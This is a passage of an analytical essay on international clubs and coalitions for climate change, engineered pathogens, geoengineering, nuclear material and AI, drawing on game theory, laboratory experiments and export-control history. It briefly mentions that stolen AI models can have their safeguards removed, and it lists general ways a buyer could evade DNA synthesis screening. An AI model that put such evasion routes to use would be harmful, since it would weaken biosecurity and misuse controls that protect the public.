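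### A carbon border charge in practice

The closest existing measure is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Since January 2026 it has charged importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods, such as steel, cement and aluminium. The charge falls if the producer has already paid a carbon price at home, which gives other governments some reason to price carbon themselves.

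Europe's carbon border charge is only partial evidence for a club, because its main purpose is to prevent leakage. Barrett explained in 2008 that a border tax of this kind can stop foreign producers from undercutting domestic ones but does not solve the free-rider problem. Most of a country's emissions come from things it never exports. Nordhaus gives the example of American coal-fired power stations, a major source of emissions in a country that exported less than 1% of its electricity. A charge on the carbon in traded goods would hardly affect them, so he prefers a tariff on all imports. The European charge can show whether other governments will accept a climate charge at the border, and how many will respond by adopting carbon prices. It has not been in force long enough to settle either question, and even if it succeeded, it would be a weak test of Nordhaus's larger penalty.

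### Will members really impose the penalty?

Penalties usually hurt the states that impose them. Nordhaus gives the example of European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which tend to raise energy prices in Europe. He argues that a small tariff can instead benefit a large economy, because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep their customers and so bear part of the tax. In his model, the United States would gain $23 billion a year from a 2% tariff even if it were the club's only member. This would also help the club get started, since even the first state to act would gain.

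But the gain lasts only if other countries don't retaliate. Nordhaus assumes they won't, because governments will first have amended trade law to forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find this hard to believe. States keep their tariffs low because they expect others to do the same, and once the club raises its tariffs, outsiders no longer have that reason to keep theirs low.

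Their model shows how much retaliation matters. Let n be the number of states, g what a state gains by not contributing, and c what each of two states loses when they put tariffs on each other. If outsiders retaliate, joining pays only when the number of other states already in the club exceeds

(n − 1)/2 + g/(2c).

In the example with 100 states, g is 0.7 and c is 0.01, so the tipping point is 49.5 + 35 = 84.5. A state would join only if at least 85 others were members, compared with about 70 when outsiders accept the penalty without retaliating. The tipping point is always more than half of the other states, so a government that thinks each of the others is as likely to stay out as to join will stay out. If g is greater than c × (n − 1), which is what a state would lose in a trade war with all the others, joining is not worthwhile however large the club is.

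Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when trade is valuable enough, penalties can keep a club stable once every state has joined, even with retaliation. The danger is that states try to form such a club, fail to reach the tipping point, and end up with trade barriers and no public good.

### Clubs in the laboratory

No climate treaty has tested these predictions, because none so far has been a club that penalises outsiders. Casari and Tavoni (2024), in *Climate clubs in the laboratory*, therefore tested a small version on 315 students in Bologna. The students played for 30 rounds in fixed groups of three, whose members stood for a large, a medium and a small country. In each round, a player received 12 points and either kept them or gave them all to a common account. Each gift was worth 18 points to the group as a whole but less than 12 to the giver.

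In the club version, players could choose a treaty that committed them to contribute if at least one other player also chose it, and to fine anyone who did not contribute. Unlike with Nordhaus's tariff, players who imposed a fine lost something themselves, in this case 1 point. The target lost 2 points if large, 5 if medium and 8 if small. Players who had been fined could fine their punishers on the same terms. Other groups played with no treaty or fines, or with only some of the club's features.

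With neither treaty nor fines, players contributed 44% of the time. In the club version, they chose to contribute 65% of the time, but some of those choices depended on a partner who never appeared, so they actually contributed 56% of the time. The 22-percentage-point rise that the paper highlights is therefore a rise in intentions. Actual contributions rose by 13 points, and the evidence for that rise is fairly weak (p = 0.07, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time).

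Average earnings fell from 14.8 points a round to 13.7, because fines in both directions took away more than the extra contributions added. Small countries' earnings dropped from 15.3 to 12.8, while large countries' earnings hardly changed. Conditional promises alone didn't help either. Groups that could promise to contribute if others did, but could not fine anyone, contributed 41% of the time. Most players who made such promises would probably have contributed anyway.

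Casari and Tavoni call the experiment a stress test. It was harsher than Nordhaus's model in two ways, since punishers lost something by punishing and their targets could hit back. But the software carried out every treaty promise automatically, which no institution does for governments. The result suggests that a club can produce more cooperation and still leave its members worse off if it has to keep using its penalties because the threat of them isn't enough.

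Barrett and Dannenberg tested how groups get past the tipping point. In their experiment, 600 students in groups of five chose between two games. In the first, trade was not at risk and contributions to the public good were voluntary. In the second, players who didn't contribute lost trade with those who did, and retaliation was automatic. Under the unilateral rule, a single vote switched the whole group to the second game, and nobody was bound to contribute. Under the multilateral rule, the switch needed three or four votes out of five, depending on the tipping point, and those who had voted for it had to contribute.

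When trade was worth a lot, 19 of 20 groups tried the linked game under each rule. Fifteen of them coordinated well under the unilateral rule, and almost all did under the multilateral one. The difference was much larger when trade was worth less. All 20 groups tried linking unilaterally, but fewer than half coordinated successfully, while about 15 tried it multilaterally and succeeded. Requiring a minimum number of votes made groups slower to begin but prevented most failed attempts. The groups were small and the players knew the payoffs in advance, whereas governments disagree about them. Still, the experiment gives a good reason to delay penalties until enough states have committed to imposing them.

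### Trade law and large economies

A uniform tariff on outsiders would probably break existing trade rules, and Nordhaus doesn't deny it. He wants governments to amend the rules openly, because he thinks that stretching an obscure exception to cover the club would damage its legitimacy. But many of the states whose consent he needs are the ones the tariff is meant to hit. Barrett and Dannenberg described the World Trade Organization's position as ambiguous, although its past rulings suggested that it would be more favorable to a joint effort than to one country's measures. A club against weapons or dangerous pathogens might have a better legal case, because trade rules include an exception for essential security interests.

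Large economies lose a smaller share of their output when they are excluded, since they have big markets of their own. The $15.6 billion that the United States would lose outside Nordhaus's club was only about 0.1% of its output at the time. But size isn't what mainly determines who joins in his model. Across the 40 versions with a tariff, the European Union takes part in 83%, the United States in 70%, China in 63% and South Africa in 45%. South Africa has a small economy, but joining is expensive for it because it emits so much carbon per dollar of output.

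A modest but well-aimed penalty can also change a large state's policy. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled against them. Barrett recounts that the European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that had decided the previous presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The threat was credible because the European Union had the legal right to carry it out and domestic reasons to do so. The European Union also wanted only the steel tariffs removed, a much smaller concession than changing how a country produces its energy or defends itself.

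### Rewards as well as penalties

A club could pay reluctant states to join, as in the earlier example of four states that paid a fifth to protect the weakest link. Nordhaus leaves such payments out of his model because bargaining over them can break up a coalition. Suppose three regions gain 300 by cooperating and share it equally, but a majority can change the terms. Two regions can then agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third. The third can offer one of the two a better deal, and the bargaining could go on indefinitely. Nordhaus would still exempt the poorest countries until their incomes rise.

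Experiments give some support to his caution. In *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues let players pay one another to hold back from excessive geoengineering. In theory the payments should have worked well, but they had only a modest effect, especially when several players had to agree. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes instead that members get money back from a common fund when they cut their emissions. This is meant to reward joining, staying and complying, which penalties on outsiders alone may fail to do. Because members pay in advance, the club can withhold their money without starting a trade dispute, but states must first be willing to pay in.

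### From carbon to catastrophe

A club has to ensure that a state loses more than it gains by staying outside. This may be feasible for laboratory safety, where a state outside the club saves little more than the price of inspections and better equipment. Reserving research funding for countries with safe laboratories might well be enough to outweigh those savings.

Weapons and frontier AI are harder cases because the most a club can take away from a state is what the state gains from dealing with its members. In the example, a club of 99 can inflict a penalty of 0.99, which outweighs the 0.7 that a state saves by not contributing. If breaking the rules also brought a military advantage worth 5, the state would gain 5.7, far more than the club could take away. A government can weigh a tariff against the cost of cleaner power stations, but if it expects AI to give it a decisive military advantage,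 it may think any tariff worth paying. It may also expect to be strong enough afterwards to make other states lift the tariff.

The penalty must be larger still if members can cheat in secret. A country's carbon price is public, but a weapons programme or a large AI training run may not be. If the club catches only half of those who cheat, the penalty in the example has to double from 0.7 to 1.4 to deter them equally well. Better verification can therefore reduce the penalty the club needs.

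Partial membership is also less useful against a weakest-link risk. In Nordhaus's model, with a target of $25 and a tariff of 1%, six of the 15 regions stay outside, but the club still produces gains of $34 billion a year. Against a weakest-link risk, the same nine members might achieve nothing. Nordhaus notes that his model leaves out catastrophic thresholds, beyond which damage would be unlimited. He thinks a coalition facing such a threshold might survive one country leaving, but not several countries coming and going.

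The choice of penalty also matters more for catastrophic risks than for climate change. A tariff on an outsider's goods doesn't make its power stations dirtier, but a state that loses access to safety research or disease data may run its dangerous programmes less carefully. A club against catastrophic risk would do better to share that knowledge with everyone and withhold something else, such as the materials and equipment that the dangerous activity requires, which supplier groups already withhold.

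## Which catastrophic risks can a coalition reduce?

A coalition can penalise outsiders or deny them what a dangerous activity requires, but whether that reduces a risk depends largely on the technology. The economics of clubs implies five conditions for it to work.

### Five conditions

A coalition that leaves some states out is useful only if partial coverage lowers the risk. Most catastrophes are a matter of chance, so a partial coalition can help. The weakest-link formula, under which partial coverage achieves nothing, fits harms that the least careful state is certain to cause. Suppose ten states each have a 1% chance per year of starting a pandemic by accident. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If eight of the states form a club and cut their own chance to 0.1% each, the total falls to 2.8%, even if the other two change nothing. But leakage can reverse the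 gain. If risky research moved to the two outsiders and raised their chance to 5% each, the total would be 10.5%, higher than before the club existed.

Members must also be able to withhold something that outsiders want, whether or not it is related to the danger. India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol because it planned to make and use more of the gases the treaty restricted. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India signed in 1992, after members' refusal to trade in these gases with outsiders had shrunk India's potential market and rich countries had offered to help pay for the change.

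Some outsiders will refuse any bargain, but a coalition may still be able to stop them if the dangerous activity needs scarce inputs. A terrorist group doesn't care about tariffs, but it can't build a nuclear bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Members can control an input if it has few suppliers and no easy substitute, and if buyers can't copy it. Information doesn't meet the last condition, because anyone who obtains a file can copy it and pass it on.

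A coalition can reduce a risk only if its members can see the activity that causes it, because a penalty deters only those who expect members to notice. Being able to see the activity also reassures members that the others are complying. They may see only part of it, as when a satellite shows a new building but not what people do inside.

Finally, outsiders must catch up more slowly than members can respond. Suppose members need two years to discover an outsider's programme, agree on a response and carry it out. Export controls would then have to delay the outsider by more than two years to give members time to act.

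A coalition needs to control scarce inputs or have something else that outsiders badly want. Either way, the risk must be one that the coalition can reduce without full membership.

| Risk | Does partial coverage help? | Can members deny something outsiders want? | Are the inputs scarce? | Is the activity visible? | Do outsiders catch up slowly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
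| Engineered pathogens | Somewhat | To states, a little; to terrorists, hardly | Only some made-to-order DNA | No | No |
| Solar geoengineering | Only if every state willing to act joins | Trade and aid, but not the technology | No | Yes | No, but the effects fade |
| AI misuse | Until a capable model spreads | Yes, chips and access to models | For training, but not for copying | Poorly | Disputed |
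| Loss of control of AI | Only if nearly all capable developers join | Yes, mainly chips | Yes, at present | Data centres are, their use is not | Disputed |

### Nuclear material and engineered pathogens

Nuclear material comes closest to meeting all five conditions. A partial coalition helps because each store of uranium or plutonium that a government guards properly leaves thieves one fewer target. States that want nuclear power need fuel, reactors and technical help, which members can withhold. Uranium ore is fairly common, but turning it into bomb material requires enrichment plants or reactors that are expensive and take years to build. Large plants are hard to hide, though a small enrichment plant may escape notice for a while.

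These answers apply to states and groups that don't yet have nuclear weapons. A coalition that guards uranium does nothing about existing arsenals, and the states that own them are harder to inspect. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, observe that the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly monitors regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything as invasive.

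Engineered pathogens are nearly the opposite case. Safer laboratories in some countries reduce the number of accidents, as in the example of the ten states, but a coalition has little power over someone who wants to cause a pandemic. Hospitals, universities and breweries use much of the same equipment, such as incubators, centrifuges and fermenters, so a coalition can't withhold it without badly disrupting medicine and industry. Scientists have published the genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses, along with methods for growing and altering them, and nobody can take that knowledge back. A weapons laboratory may also look like a vaccine laboratory from the outside.

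DNA synthesis is the best remaining point of control. Someone who has a virus's published sequence but no sample must turn it into physical DNA. Most laboratories order long pieces of DNA from specialised companies because they are difficult to make. A company can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. The need for such checks became clear in 2017, when Canadian scientists announced that they had assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA.

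A buyer can get around DNA screening by splitting an order among several companies, choosing one that doesn't screen, or buying a benchtop machine that makes DNA. Screening also does little to stop someone who alters a pathogen taken from nature or orders a sequence not yet recognised as dangerous. A coalition of the main suppliers could make an attack harder, especially for people without much skill, but national laws would have to make screening compulsory.

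### The free driver

Solar geoengineering reverses the free-rider problem. One state may do too much, because acting is cheap and the effects reach everyone. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) calls this the "free driver" problem. It cites an estimate that offsetting the warming projected for this century would cost about $8 billion a year, probably using modified aircraft to release sulphates at high altitude. Any determined country with a medium-sized economy could do that if nobody stopped it.

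In his model, each state i prefers a certain amount of geoengineering, xᵢ. Every unit above that amount costs its citizens λ, and every unit below it costs them 1 − λ. Weitzman assumes that λ is more than a half, because overdoing it is more dangerous than underdoing it. If states act alone and can't undo what others have done, the amount that everyone gets is

y = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

This is the best-shot formula, except that here the state that does most may harm the others.

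Suppose five states of equal size want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of geoengineering, and λ is three quarters. The state that wants 10 units releases them and has no loss. The other four get far more than they want, and their losses add up to 25.5. Total losses would be only 4 with no geoengineering, and would be lowest, at 3.75, with one unit.

Weitzman proposes a vote that would reach the best amount. Raising the level would need three quarters of the votes, weighted by population, while a quarter would be enough to lower it. In the example, four of the five states (80%) would vote to go from zero to one, but only three (60%) would vote to go from one to two, so the level stays at one. Weitzman proves that the rule works whenever every state has the same λ. He also calls his proposal almost surely naive, since there are few precedents for binding votes among states. Somebody would have to make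 the state that wanted 10 units accept the result, even if it were losing its harvests to heat.

*Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) criticizes Weitzman's game for leaving out sanctions and counter-geoengineering, either of which a coalition could use against a free driver. Counter-geoengineering means cancelling the cooling, for instance by releasing a warming gas such as methane. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) argues that a country that wanted only moderate cooling would have no plausible way to stop counter-geoengineering without a large conflict. If a coalition used it, the free driver would no longer decide for everyone, but a war could follow.

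Sanctions look more promising, because a coalition would have time to use them. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 released particles that cooled the planet by about 0.5°C, but the effect disappeared within a year or two. A state that wanted lasting cooling would therefore have to keep releasing particles from aircraft year after year, in view of other states. Members with large markets could threaten to restrict its trade unless it stopped, or offer to pay for flood defences and food imports if it did. They would have the least influence over a government that believed its country's survival was at stake.

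### The AI chip supply chain

AI systems need algorithms, data and compute. As Emery-Xu and colleagues note, software and data are easy to copy, share and steal, which leaves compute as the input that a coalition can best control. The most advanced AI chips depend on four kinds of work that few countries can do:

- Design is the planning of a chip's circuits. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a note from a Japanese bank, credits the American company Nvidia with over 80% of the market for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI calculations. Its main rivals outside China are American too, so the United States government can restrict sales of nearly all the leading designs.
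- Lithography is the printing of those circuits onto silicon with light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. The Netherlands decides whether to license their export, and the United States has influence because the machines contain American technology.
- Fabrication is the making of the chip itself, layer by layer, in a factory. TSMC, based in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are much smaller alternatives.
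- Memory holds the data that the chip works on. AI chips need a fast kind called high-bandwidth memory, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

An outsider that lacks any one of these can't make competitive chips in large numbers, even if it has mastered the other three. The Chinese company Huawei designs its own AI chips, but *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that in 2026 the company will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Without foreign memory chips, that share could be around 1% by 2028. Supplying memory therefore gives South Korea power over China's AI industry, even though no South Korean company rivals Nvidia in chip design.

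The members of a chip coalition may not use this power consistently. Epoch AI reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power after tighter American controls paused Nvidia's official exports, but that Nvidia was then preparing to sell China a more advanced chip, the H200. Such sales earn money for the seller's country but weaken the coalition's control over chip supplies, as does smuggling. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that trade data were consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

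The finished chips are also concentrated in a few countries. Using 2025–26 estimates from Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, MUFG puts the United States' share of frontier AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at under 5%. Epoch AI's ownership data support the American figure. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI cautions that a company may build data centres outside its home country, so ownership doesn't establish where the chips are. Its estimates for China also leave out smuggled chips.

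### AI misuse and loss of control

On these figures, a coalition of every country except China would have about 85% of frontier compute. Whether that is enough depends on which AI risk the coalition is meant to reduce.

Chips matter less for misuse than they first appear to. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of them, but copying the finished model takes almost none, and running a copy takes far fewer than training it did. Some dangerous systems need few chips even to train. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how a small American drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours. The results, worrying even if nobody made the molecules, included the nerve agent VX and many substances that the software predicted would be far more toxic.

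A coalition can reduce misuse as long as only its members have the most capable models. Members can require companies to keep the models on their own servers and give customers access over the internet, so that the companies can refuse dangerous requests and cut off users who keep making them. If somebody steals or publishes a model, people outside the coalition can remove its safeguards and use it without being monitored. Partial coverage therefore helps until outsiders can produce or obtain a model of the same quality.

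The case for a coalition is stronger for loss of control in one respect, because most states can't build a frontier model without chips that the coalition controls. But a coalition helps much less if a capable developer stays outside it. The writer Dror Poleg, using Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Without China, a coalition could have 85% of the world's chips and still leave one of the two leading countries free to build a dangerous system. Such a coalition would reduce the number of developers who might lose control, and it might slow the rest.

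Data centres are easy to find, partly because they use so much power. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. It is much harder to tell whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to resist close inspection, particularly where AI serves as a cyberweapon. Unlike an artillery shell, a cyberweapon loses most of its value when a rival learns how it works.

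Chips may also be too small a reward for a major power. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. A coalition can therefore do a lot to reduce the risk of loss of control from states that are years from the frontier, but much less to reduce it from a rival that has nearly reached the frontier.

### Does fear of catastrophe make cooperation easier?

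*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) shows that fear of a catastrophe that would ruin every state can deter states as a penalty would, if they know exactly where the danger point lies.

He considers a game in which six players have €40 each. They must contribute €120 between them, or each faces a 90% chance of losing whatever he has left. Under a treaty among all six, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If one leaves, the other five do best to pay only €84 in total. The player who left must then pay the missing €36 or face the catastrophe, and can expect to keep only €4 either way, so nobody gains by leaving. In Barrett's ordinary participation game, states stayed outside because the members would go on protecting them, but here the members can safely contribute less because the player who left will make up the shortfall rather than risk the catastrophe.

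This threat disappears when nobody knows where the danger point is, because a state that does slightly less makes the catastrophe only slightly more likely and saves the cost of the effort it withheld.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how sensitive collective action is to the amount of uncertainty about a danger point. They recruited 500 students in Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten that cost €1 each. Every contributed chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of the danger point, each player lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and made nonbinding pledges, then chose their contributions. In four of the five versions, they knew only the range from which a computer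 would randomly pick the danger point after they had contributed.

Suppose everyone contributes 15 chips and the danger point is known to be 150. Holding back one expensive chip would save a player €1 but lose him €15.05, so he contributes it. If the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200, holding back the chip makes catastrophe only one percentage point more likely. He still saves €1, but now loses an average of €0.15 from the added risk and the €0.05 the chip would have earned him, so he is €0.80 better off on average.

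In general, the players can sustain full cooperation if the range is no wider than

X / (c − b),

where X is the loss from catastrophe, c the cost of an expensive chip and b what each chip earns the player. In the experiment this is 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

| Danger point | Width of range | Groups that avoided catastrophe for certain | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
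| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10; the other six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | none; one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between a width of 10 and a width of 20, as the theory had predicted. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. Barrett's lecture slides, *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, explain that, in theory, players who expect to lose somewhere between £10 and £20 will act as if the loss were £15.

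Unlike these students, who made a single decision, governments can learn as they go. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment that allowed for such learning, in which 240 people played over ten rounds in groups of six. Some knew from the start that their group needed to give $120. Others knew only that the amount was between $0 and $240, and some of these received a narrower range halfway through. Of the groups that knew the figure, 90% gave at least $120, compared with 30% of those never given a narrower range. Narrowing the range to between $84 and $156 raised this share to only 40%, while narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised it to 70%. With ten groups in each version, even the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups with the narrowest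 range gave the $132 that would have made them safe, although it would have cost each player $22.

Barrett and Dannenberg also ran a game modelled on the Paris Agreement, in which players reviewed one another's pledges. Inside Climate News reports that players under this peer pressure set higher targets and pledged more than players without the reviews, but contributed barely more.

### AI's disputed danger point

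Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be to escape human control, and some experts doubt that such a level is within reach. AI companies and governments are therefore more like the players who knew only that the figure was between 100 and 200 than the players who knew it exactly. They may be worse off, because the players at least agreed on the range.

A state might gain 20 from each step forward in AI and lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. If the danger point is equally likely to be at any of the next 100 steps, the next step carries an expected loss of 10, so the state takes it. If ten states would each lose 1,000, their combined expected loss is 100. If research showed that the danger point was within the next ten steps, the first state's own expected loss would be 100, and it would stop out of self-interest. It might still go on if it thought a rival would take the step anyway,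 because then stopping would not make it any safer.

In theory, a bigger catastrophe makes restraint easier. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, raising the loss from €15 to €150 would allow full cooperation over a range about 158 chips wide, wider than the range in the most uncertain version of their game. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction could argue that the loss is so large that uncertainty no longer matters. But the argument works only for governments that share that expectation. A government that sees only a 1% chance that the catastrophe is possible will treat a loss of 1,000 as a loss of 10.

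Whether states race also depends on what they expect to gain by winning. The personal blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025) points out that a state has little to gain from winning if it is likely to lose control of what it builds. Public demonstrations that powerful models fail in ways their makers did not intend could therefore make racing less tempting. This is plausible, but the evidence would have to convince rival governments at about the same time, and before the dangerous system was built.

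Governments could instead agree on a limit of their own, such as a maximum amount of compute for training a model, and everyone would then know exactly where it was. But a state that exceeded the limit might suffer no harm and might gain a lead, so fear of catastrophe would not keep states within it. The limit would need inspections and penalties, like any other agreement to show restraint.

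## How well have clubs controlled dangerous technologies so far?

Governments have used clubs to curb dangerous trade since the 1970s, and five of these clubs have existed long enough to be judged. Four are supplier groups. The fifth, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), sets rules against money laundering and terrorist finance and publicly names countries that don't meet them.

| Club | Founded | What prompted it | Members | What an outsider can lose |
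|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | India's nuclear test of 1974 | 48 | Reactors, fuel and equipment, unless it accepts inspections |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Iraq's use of chemical weapons | 43, including the EU | Chemicals, microbes and equipment that members think it might misuse |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | The spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons | 35 | Large rockets and their parts |
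| Financial Action Task Force | 1989 | Drug money | About 40 | Quick and cheap dealings with foreign banks |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | The end of the Cold War embargo on communist states | 42 | Arms and advanced technology, where individual members refuse to sell |

None of the five clubs has a founding treaty. All decide by consensus, and each member applies the decisions through its own laws. A member that ignores the club's rules breaks a promise to the others, but the club has no court and cannot fine it.

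### Nuclear supplies and the exception for India

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by meeting in London and became known as "the London Club" (European Leadership Network). Because they were also competitors, a supplier that insisted on inspections risked losing the sale to one that didn't. In *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Reitmann (2025) describes the group's guidelines as a common standard for countries competing in the same market.

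One set of guidelines covers goods made for nuclear use, such as reactors and fuel, and the other covers dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* says members should refuse nuclear trade with governments that don't accept international inspections. Since 1992 most buyers have had to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites, not only the one that receives the goods. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a profile by an American security organisation, says a new member needs the consent of all existing members and must accept both sets of guidelines.

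Exclusion from nuclear trade made nuclear power more expensive for India but did not persuade it to give up nuclear weapons. For three decades India could buy little nuclear fuel or equipment abroad, and by 2008 its reactors were running well below capacity for lack of uranium. But it went on building weapons and tested them again in 1998.

The effect of the suppliers' rules on other countries is harder to isolate. Since 1975 only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built their first nuclear weapons, far fewer countries than many people expected at the time, and South Africa later dismantled its own. However, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A state that never built a bomb may have lacked the parts, or it may have felt safe without one.

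In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the requirement to accept inspections at all its nuclear sites. The United States had negotiated a nuclear trade deal with India and pressed the other members to approve the exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted at first but then agreed. In return, India opened its civilian reactors to inspectors, but not its weapons plants, and repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons.

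Supporters of the exemption could point out that 34 years of isolation had not disarmed India, and that inspectors would now see more of its industry. Critics argue that exempting a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty weakened the group's credibility, according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, an Indian reference page from GKToday. A practical objection was that imported fuel for civilian reactors left India free to use more of its own uranium for weapons. China, a member since 2004, later supplied more reactors to Pakistan, arguing that an older agreement covered them.

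The critics have the better case, at least about the club. The United States, its most powerful member, decided that a large market and a strategic partner mattered more than the rule. Any member could have blocked the exemption, but a small state would have faced serious consequences for defying Washington. When India applied for full membership in 2016, China was the main objector, and India was not admitted because the club required consensus. Consensus formally gives every member the same veto, but great powers can use it more often because they have less to fear from other members.

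The group now also has to keep growing if it is to include most suppliers, as it did when it began. The European Leadership Network notes that many states outside it can export goods useful to a weapons programme, but that each new member makes consensus harder to reach.

### Did the missile club stop anyone?

Until the 1970s, governments treated missiles much like other weapons. Henry Kissinger was willing to give Israel Pershing missiles in exchange for a peace agreement with Egypt after the 1973 war, although Israel got the less capable Lance instead, according to *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. By 1987 the G7 countries had decided that missiles were different and formed the Missile Technology Control Regime. Its strictest rule covers rockets that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for 300 kilometres. Members should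 almost never export these rockets or their most important parts, and should license a longer list of other items case by case. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* lists Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as non-members that the members recognise as following the rules.

Experts disagree about what the club has achieved. *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) argues that the world has suppressed the spread of missiles for weapons of mass destruction "to a remarkable degree", despite tests by North Korea and Iran. An older article from the Arms Control Association calls the club's achievements "minimal at best and dubious at worst".

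Supporters and sceptics of the club argue largely from the same cases. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq abandoned their joint Condor II missile, and Brazil, Libya, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan gave up missile or space-rocket programmes. Supporters credit the club for this, while the sceptical article accepts only that the embargo on technology was a contributing factor in the strongest cases.

That is probably about right, because nearly all these states had other reasons to stop. Argentina's government was short of money in the early 1990s and wanted better relations with Washington. South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for their defence, and South Africa was giving up its nuclear weapons at about the same time. To show that the embargo made the difference, a researcher would need similar states that faced no embargo and went on to build missiles. Those are hard to find,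 since the embargo applied to nearly everyone at once.

According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the members never had exclusive control of missile technology, and purchases by Iran, Iraq and Libya forced them to revise their lists. North Korea, which also exported missiles, kept improving its own. These failures suggest that an embargo works best on states that need foreign parts and don't want missiles very badly, and that other states pay more and wait longer for them.

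The prospect of joining the Missile Technology Control Regime seems to have encouraged some disarmament. Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed old missiles, including Soviet-era Scuds, partly in order to join. But members don't always keep their promises. In 2002 the American government's audit office found that 65% of them were failing to report refused exports on time, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*. These reports matter because a buyer refused by one member will usually try another. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a fellow member, has since made consensus even harder to reach (SIPRI 2022).

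### Chemicals and microbes

Iraq made the chemical weapons it used against Iran in the 1980s partly from ingredients bought from Western companies. Several governments then restricted exports, but their lists differed, so Iraq could still buy ingredients restricted in one country from another. Australia proposed that they adopt the same list, and the Australia Group first met in 1985. The group later added microbes, toxins and equipment such as fermenters to the list.

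Members require a licence for these exports and refuse it when they suspect a weapons programme. They don't ban the exports outright because most buyers want the goods for medicine, farming or industry. Members also agree not to approve a sale that another member has refused without consulting that member first. Otherwise, a careful government that refused a sale would hand the order to a competitor in another country.

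It is hard to say how many weapons the Australia Group has prevented. Its controls made ingredients for chemical weapons harder for Iraq to buy, but Iraq used middlemen and learned to make more of the ingredients itself. Since 1997 the Chemical Weapons Convention has banned the weapons and restricted trade in some of the same chemicals, so the group's separate effect is almost impossible to measure. Export controls also don't stop domestic buyers. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo used front companies to buy chemicals inside Japan, a founding member of the Australia Group, and released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

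### Deadlock in the Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies withheld advanced technology from communist states through a club called COCOM. After the Soviet Union collapsed, COCOM's 17 members wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the high-technology market, as NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains. They replaced COCOM with a broader club, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which included Russia. It had 33 founding states, according to *General Debate Statement* by Molnár (2026), the head of its secretariat.

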